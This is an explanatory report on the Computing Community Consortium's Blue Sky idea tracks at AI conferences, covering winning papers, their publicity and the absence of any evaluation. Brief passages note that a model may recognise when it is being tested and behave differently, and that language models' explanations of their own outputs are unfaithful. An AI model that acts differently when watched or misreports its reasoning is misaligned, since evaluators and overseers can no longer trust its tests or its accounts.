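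In Cohen's example of a better system, a user asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing. The system infers that the user wants to go to the cinema to watch it. That requires a ticket, so the system checks whether any are left. If the showing has sold out, the location alone wouldn't help the user, so the system gives it with a warning and offers tickets at another cinema the next evening.

After the conference, Wright (2020) posted Cohen's explanation of his idea in *Great Innovative Idea*. Cohen pointed out that a family assistant would need to keep track of several people's beliefs and aims at once. It might have to represent that a mother knows her child's birthday, even if the assistant doesn't know the date, so that it could work out whom to ask. He also expected such a system to be harder to deceive, because it would treat a user's statement as evidence of what the user wanted it to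 believe rather than simply accept it.

Language models have made much of Cohen's complaint out of date. An agent with access to a booking site can interpret "the earliest time available", find that a showing has sold out and look for another, without Cohen's logical forms or a separate planner. He was right about what people would want from an assistant, but apparently wrong that the existing technology could not be extended to provide it.

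Cohen's argument about explanation has held up better. A system that chooses its words to carry out an explicit plan can report that plan when asked why it said something. A language model's explanation of what it said is less reliable, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. Cohen kept working on the older approach, and in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Systems* (Cohen, 2021) he announced a talk on a plan-based system he was building at Openstream, where he was chief scientist.

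### Predicting where a system will fail

Two AI systems can each answer 80 per cent of test questions correctly and fail on completely different ones, so a hospital or a bank can't tell from the average which to use for a particular job. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed keeping the detailed results and training a second model, called an assessor, on them. The assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), estimates the probability of a result r given a system profile π and a problem description μ.

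In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that every deployed AI system come with an assessor, which could, for example, pass a case to a person before the system got it wrong. The title plays on a basic rule of machine learning, which forbids training a system on the questions that will test it. In this proposal, only the assessor learns from the test results. *The Science of Rejection*, which won first place at HCOMP in 2021 according to the Computing Community Consortium, is about the related question of when people should reject a model's prediction.

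An assessor needs a description of problems that works across very different tests, and a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed later developed one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to rate each question on 18 scales, according to how much it demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or of knowledge such as natural science. The researchers used these ratings to measure each model's abilities on the same scales, and trained an assessor that predicted success well even on new tasks and benchmarks. Other researchers soon used ratings of this kind to pick smaller sets of test questions, which cost less to run. In *Scales++* (2025), they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate questions from 0 to 5 on 16 dimensions.

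This is the clearest case of an AAAI Blue Sky paper leading to a working method, although its proposal for deployed systems has not become normal practice. An assessor also has to assume that a system will behave in use as it did in tests. That assumption is reasonable for a program that classifies X-rays under stable conditions, but much less reasonable for an agent on a long task, where an early choice changes how hard later steps are, or for a model that can recognise when someone is testing it.

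### Many accounts and false identities

The HCOMP and ICMI tracks produced two winning papers about impersonation. Vincent Conitzer, whose work on moral decisions had won at AAAI-17, took first place at HCOMP in 2020 with *Using Human Cognitive Limitations to Enable New Systems*. In an introduction posted by the Computing Community Consortium, he traced his interest to people who open several accounts to vote repeatedly or renew a free trial forever. A website can demand a passport or a credit card, but many users would rather not give one. Conitzer instead proposed using tasks that, because of the limits of the human mind, a person can do once but not several times.

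A memory test he had designed years before shows how this could work. A new user studies random pairings, such as "cars are green", and then recalls them. Someone who returns for a second account sees the same objects with different colours, and sometimes gives an old colour by mistake. If too many mistakes match the pairings from an earlier test, the website can refuse the account without learning who the person is.

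A person could cheat on this test with pencil and paper. A language model that reads the screen would make cheating even easier, since it can answer correctly any number of times without confusing one session with another. The approach now looks usable only where someone can make sure the person is working unaided, which makes it much less appealing for ordinary websites.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft won first place at ICMI in 2022 with *On the Horizon: Interactive and Compositional Deepfakes*, about the dangers of software that impersonates specific people. An interactive deepfake can hold a conversation with someone else's face and voice, so a victim who asks a question to check the speaker's identity gets a plausible answer. A compositional deepfake combines several fakes, often with real events, into one false history. For instance, a forged recording of a minister is more convincing if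 forged letters that seem to confirm it appeared a month earlier.

Voice cloning and fast language models have since made interactive deepfakes practical. Compositional deepfakes are harder to judge, because a successful one would look like ordinary evidence from several sources. Checking each item separately may not be enough, and Horvitz's distinction is useful mainly because it draws attention to the story the items form together.

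### Other winners, and a benchmark among them

The CCC's blog names first-place winners from several other AI conferences, though the record has gaps.

| Conference | First-place papers |
|---|---|
| AAMAS 2020 | Murukannaiah and colleagues, *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*; Dignum and Dignum, *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* |
| HCOMP 2020 | Conitzer, *Using Human Cognitive Limitations to Enable New Systems* |
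| AAMAS 2021 | Yang and colleagues, *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* |
| ICMI 2021 | Pentland, *Optimized Human-A.I. Group Decision Making* |
| HCOMP 2021 | Sayin and colleagues, *The Science of Rejection* |
| ICMI 2022 | Horvitz, *On the Horizon* |
| ICMI 2023 | Vatavu, *From Natural to Non-Natural Interaction* |
| KDD Health Day 2025 | Qiu and colleagues, *RephQA* |
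| AAMAS 2026 | Delgrange, *Foundation World Models* |
| SEMANTiCS 2026 | Lippolis and Do Valle Miranda, *From Fact to Feeling* |

In the 2021 AAMAS winner, listed by the Computing Community Consortium, Yang and colleagues argued that agents that learn by facing a stream of new challenges need varied ones if they are to cope outside games. Florent Delgrange's 2026 paper proposes using world models, which predict the effects of actions, to make agents reliable in changing surroundings. Mackoul (2026), in *Announcing Blue Sky Track Winners at AAMAS 2026*, named two equal runners-up, one on logics for reasoning about strategy and the other on balancing values and norms in systems of people and machines. Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh co-wrote the paper on values and norms with others, and had shared first place in 2020 for work on ethical agents.

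At SEMANTiCS in September 2026, Anna Sofia Lippolis and Luiz Do Valle Miranda won for a paper on adding narrative to knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, so that AI systems can use the graphs when dealing with people. ICMI met in Naples in early October, but the Computing Community Consortium had not announced the ICMI winners by 23 October.

*RephQA*, the 2025 winner at KDD's Health Day, is a benchmark that tests whether language models answer public-health questions in a way ordinary readers can understand. It is an odd choice for a Blue Sky prize, because the tracks are meant for new directions rather than completed results, and the Computing Community Consortium's call had asked for "bold, visionary contributions".

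Having results should not by itself disqualify a paper. Zhu described an experiment on people, and Laird and Mohan had a working agent, but in both cases the results illustrated a much broader proposal. A benchmark could do the same if it led researchers to pursue a neglected goal. Readability may be one, since a correct medical answer is of little use to a patient who can't follow it. But a study that tests existing models can go through ordinary review, where referees can check the questions and the scoring. Untested ideas have fewer venues, and a track that gives its top prize to a benchmark serves the CCC's purpose in creating it less well.

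The timetable may have contributed. The CCC posted the call on 13 June and the deadline was 27 June, so anyone who first saw it there had two weeks. That is enough time to adapt a nearly finished study, but short for working out a new research direction. The number of submissions isn't on record, and the judges may have had few real vision papers to choose from.

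## What the tracks gave the CCC Blog and the CCC's research agenda

The statement that opens every page of the CCC Blog says the CCC aims to get computing researchers to debate ambitious long-range problems and agree on visions for research. The CCC then aims to develop the most promising visions into defined initiatives and work with funding organisations to find money for them. The blog is meant to spread these visions quickly and host discussion of them.

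The Blue Sky tracks belong at the start of this path. The Computing Community Consortium's FAQ lists four goals for them: to encourage unconventional ideas, to provide a venue that accepts them, to create a buzz at the conference and to give the session a lasting presence. None of these goals involves consensus or funding. A prize shows only that a small committee liked a paper, which doesn't establish consensus. The tracks also exclude topics suitable for a current research proposal, so the ideas are still some way from funding. The CCC had two obvious ways to take a winning idea further, its blog and its visioning workshops.

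### What the blog did for winners

The CCC uses its blog to advertise tracks and announce winners, and until 2021 it also invited winners to explain their ideas there. Between August and December 2020, it posted two calls for papers, three lists of winners and Conitzer's article on human cognitive limitations. Some announcements also appeared in *Computing Research News*, the CRA's newsletter. Wright listed the AAAI-18 winners in the March 2018 issue, and *Blue Sky Track Winners at ICMI'23* (Hunter, 2023) listed the ICMI winners in the November 2023 issue.

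These notices give titles and authors but hardly any of the ideas. Winners explained more in articles for a series that Wright (2015) introduced that April in *Great Innovative Ideas!* The series was to run monthly and replace an older feature, Highlight of the Week. Wright expected "a few" of the ideas to come from Blue Sky tracks, including the first, by the software engineering researchers Marian Petre and Daniela Damian.

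Most Blue Sky winners eventually wrote for the Computing Community Consortium's blog. Its archive has posts by at least 35 of the 57 winners, although this count may miss a few posts from early 2019.

| Year | Great Innovative Idea posts | By Blue Sky winners |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from April) | 9 | 7 |
| 2016 | 11 | 6 |
| 2017 | 11 | 4 |
| 2018 | 12 | 7 |
| 2019 | 6 | 6 |
| 2020 | 4 | 4 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 |

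At least 18 of the other 22 posts also came out of CCC events. Eleven were by researchers who had shown posters at CCC symposiums, and seven were by people who had taken part in its workshops or similar meetings. The series therefore mainly featured work the CCC had already sponsored, and the tracks were its largest source of posts. Track winners suited the series well because they already had a short, accessible idea and a reason to accept the invitation.

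More of the posts came from the geographic information conference SIGSPATIAL (11) than from AAAI (eight). The AAAI posts cover fewer than half of the 17 papers known to have won there by 2020. The last post in the series dates from November 2021, so the AAAI-22 winners had no chance to write one. The CCC still announces winners, but it seems to have stopped publishing posts that explain the papers to outsiders.

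### From prize to press coverage

Zhu won his prize for *Machine Teaching* in January 2015, and Wright posted Zhu's explanation of the work on 5 May. Zhu wrote that a teacher with a good model of a student could work out "the optimal, personalized lesson for that student". In August the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Zhu's university, ran a feature on the research, *Machine teaching research unites computer sciences, psychology* (2015). It named the prize, quoted the CCC on the purpose of the tracks, and said Zhu looked forward to "optimal, personalized lessons for real, human students".

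The wording is similar, but Zhu may have used the same line with everyone, so the university's writer may not have read the blog. The prize at least gave the university something to mention, but it had not obviously brought in money. A two-year seed grant from the university's graduate school supported the work at the time, and the team still planned to look for outside funding.

David Ackley won at AAAI-16, and the Computing Community Consortium posted his explanation on its blog on 23 March 2016. On the same day, his department at the University of New Mexico published *David Ackley wins Blue Sky Idea Award at Computing Community Consortium* (2016), a one-sentence notice that matches the blog's introduction almost word for word. Either one copied the other or both used the same text. Francesca Rossi's post on ethical principles in group decisions followed two weeks later.

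All of this is publicity, which is useful to the researcher but is no evidence that anyone took up the idea.

### Workshops, white papers and the people behind them

A CCC report or government funding call that cites a winning paper would be better evidence, as would an organiser's statement that a workshop grew out of one, but none has been found. The CCC does record such connections between its other activities. In its *2021 Highlights* (2021), it explained that a March 2020 workshop on using AI against modern slavery aimed to apply the goals of its 2019 AI roadmap. The same list includes podcasts and individual blog posts but no Blue Sky track, although the CCC sponsored at least three in 2021.

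There was a good deal of overlap between the people involved in the tracks and those in the CCC. CCC chair Greg Hager handed out the prizes at AAAI-16, as Wright reported. Shashi Shekhar of the University of Minnesota chaired the vision session at SIGSPATIAL in 2015 and shared a Blue Sky prize there in 2019, after he had left the CCC's council. In January 2021 he and Daniel Lopresti wrote a CCC white paper on intelligent infrastructure. His winning paper was about mapping trees and their position relative to urban infrastructure, so the subjects are related, but the white paper updated a series that the CCC had begun in 2017, two years before the prize.

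The most promising candidate is a September 2021 workshop on AI and operations research, the study of how to plan and allocate resources efficiently. One organiser, Pascal Van Hentenryck, had won at AAAI-15 with Michela Milano for a paper on a subject close to the workshop's. The paper was about large connected systems such as supply chains and energy networks, and the CCC had posted their complaint that people usually optimise the parts of such systems in isolation. But the workshop took place more than six years after AAAI-15, and the CCC's description of it doesn't mention the paper.

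Two of Van Hentenryck's fellow organisers also had ties to AAAI. Sven Koenig had co-chaired the AAAI-15 programme, and Sanmay Das won first place at AAAI-22, a few months after the workshop. Their cases suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the CCC and the AAAI track both look for established researchers who like to talk about where the field should go. The number of such researchers is limited, so the same names would probably recur even if the prizes had no effect.

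### Two visions of 2025

In May 2016 the CCC sponsored a track called "Visions of 2025 and Beyond" at ICSE, a software engineering conference. The title sounds like a continuation of a CCC activity described in the CCC's *Computing Visions 2025* (2015). That activity began in November 2012, when Farnam Jahanian, then in charge of computing at the National Science Foundation, asked his advisers where the field was going over the next 10 to 15 years. Two workshops followed in 2014, one on interacting with the computers around us and the other on programmable matter. Twenty-five people then discussed the results, along with lessons from four other CCC workshops, at a final roundtable in January 2015.

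The ICSE papers came 16 months too late to influence that discussion. The conference organisers may have borrowed the name from the CCC, but the CCC doesn't connect the two in its accounts. Neither of the track's co-chairs, David Rosenblum and Gail Murphy, sat on the steering committee that the CCC named for its own activity, and 2025 was a natural year to pick for anybody looking a decade ahead.

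A smaller effect of the tracks was that they began to draw organisers from among their own winners. Rosenblum and Murphy, who ran the track at ICSE, had both co-written winning papers at the Foundations of Software Engineering track less than two years earlier, in 2014. Winning may have made them more willing to organise a track, or the conference may have asked them because they were prominent in the field.

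### The 2019 roadmap

After three workshops with AI researchers, Gil and Selman (2019) set out research priorities on behalf of the CCC and AAAI in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. They asked for sustained federal spending on shared data and equipment, training, and national research centres with ten years of funding.

The roadmap reached the last step on the CCC's path. In the National Science Foundation's report *Computing Community Consortium Reverse Site Visit* (2021), a panel that had questioned the CCC's leaders at the agency in December 2019 pointed out that the agency's call for proposals for AI research institutes referred to the roadmap. The institutes might have existed without the roadmap, but no Blue Sky paper is known to have had this kind of documented influence.

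The roadmap took 13 months of intensive work, and its leaders then briefed the White House science office, the defence research agency DARPA, congressional staff and others. A Blue Sky winner had far less to do: give a talk and perhaps write a blog post.

The roadmap shares several themes with the winning papers, but these were popular subjects by 2019, and its contributors could have come across them almost anywhere. Gil and Selman wanted machines that could learn from instruction and from small amounts of data, goals close to the interests of Laird and Mohan and of Zhu. They also wanted ethics to be central to how engineers design AI systems, as several winners had urged.

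Fourteen people led the work as co-chairs, workshop chairs or steering committee members, and none of them is among the known AAAI winners. Winners may still appear among the workshop participants or in the references, but that would be weak evidence that the tracks influenced the work. John Laird, for instance, had worked on general-purpose agents since the 1980s, so someone who had never heard of his prize could have invited or cited him.

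The National Science Foundation panel's report also suggests that the CCC made little use of the tracks as a source of workshop topics. The CCC's leaders told the panel that some topics came from the top, as with the roadmap, some from discussions between its task forces, and some from the research community. The report's example of a topic from the community is thermodynamic computing, and it mentions no Blue Sky paper, although the tracks would seem an ideal source of such topics. The panel mentioned the tracks only once, in a list of improvements in communication that also included a podcast and a reworked website, and the evidence above supports that classification.

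### Has anyone evaluated the scheme?

Neither the CCC nor the National Science Foundation appears to have evaluated the Blue Sky tracks. The 2019 panel told the CCC that it "must find ways to assess its success", and suggested checking, for example, whether federal agencies considered CCC reports when setting research priorities. It also recommended rating every workshop funded since 2017 as less successful, more successful or a "home run", but didn't ask for ratings of the tracks. The National Science Foundation later gave the CCC another $5 million for two years. The Computing Research Association announced in its *CRA Bulletin* that the award would pay for a new evaluation strategy, but didn't say whether the strategy would cover the tracks.

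The CCC's submission figures measure how popular the tracks are with authors. In a recent list of its activities, the CCC makes a modest claim for the tracks, saying that they create "space for visionary and forward-looking papers", while it calls its responses to federal requests for information one of the most direct ways for researchers to inform policy. Nobody seems to have carefully evaluated the tracks, perhaps because doing so could easily cost more than the prizes.

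Citations are easy to count, but they wouldn't show that a prize had caused any later work. Committees try to pick papers that will matter, so winners should collect more citations than losers even if the prizes have no effect. For example, in July 2015 Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, Trevor Darrell and Pieter Abbeel won a prize at the robotics workshop in Rome for *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, about robots that learn to turn camera images directly into movements. Other researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times, but it had been out since April, three months before the workshop, and would surely have become well known without a travel grant.

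A fairer test would compare papers that narrowly won with papers that narrowly lost, such as the third and fourth papers in the AAMAS committee's 2013 ranking. An evaluator would need dozens of these pairs, and conferences don't normally publish their full rankings. AAAI offers another possible comparison because it kept the talks after the prizes apparently stopped, but that change came just as ChatGPT was transforming what AI researchers read and cite.

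Even a good comparison of this sort would measure only the effect of winning. The existence of a track may matter more, since it gives people a reason to write up ideas they would otherwise only have discussed. Citation data can't show how often that happened, so an evaluator would have to ask the authors, including those who didn't win.
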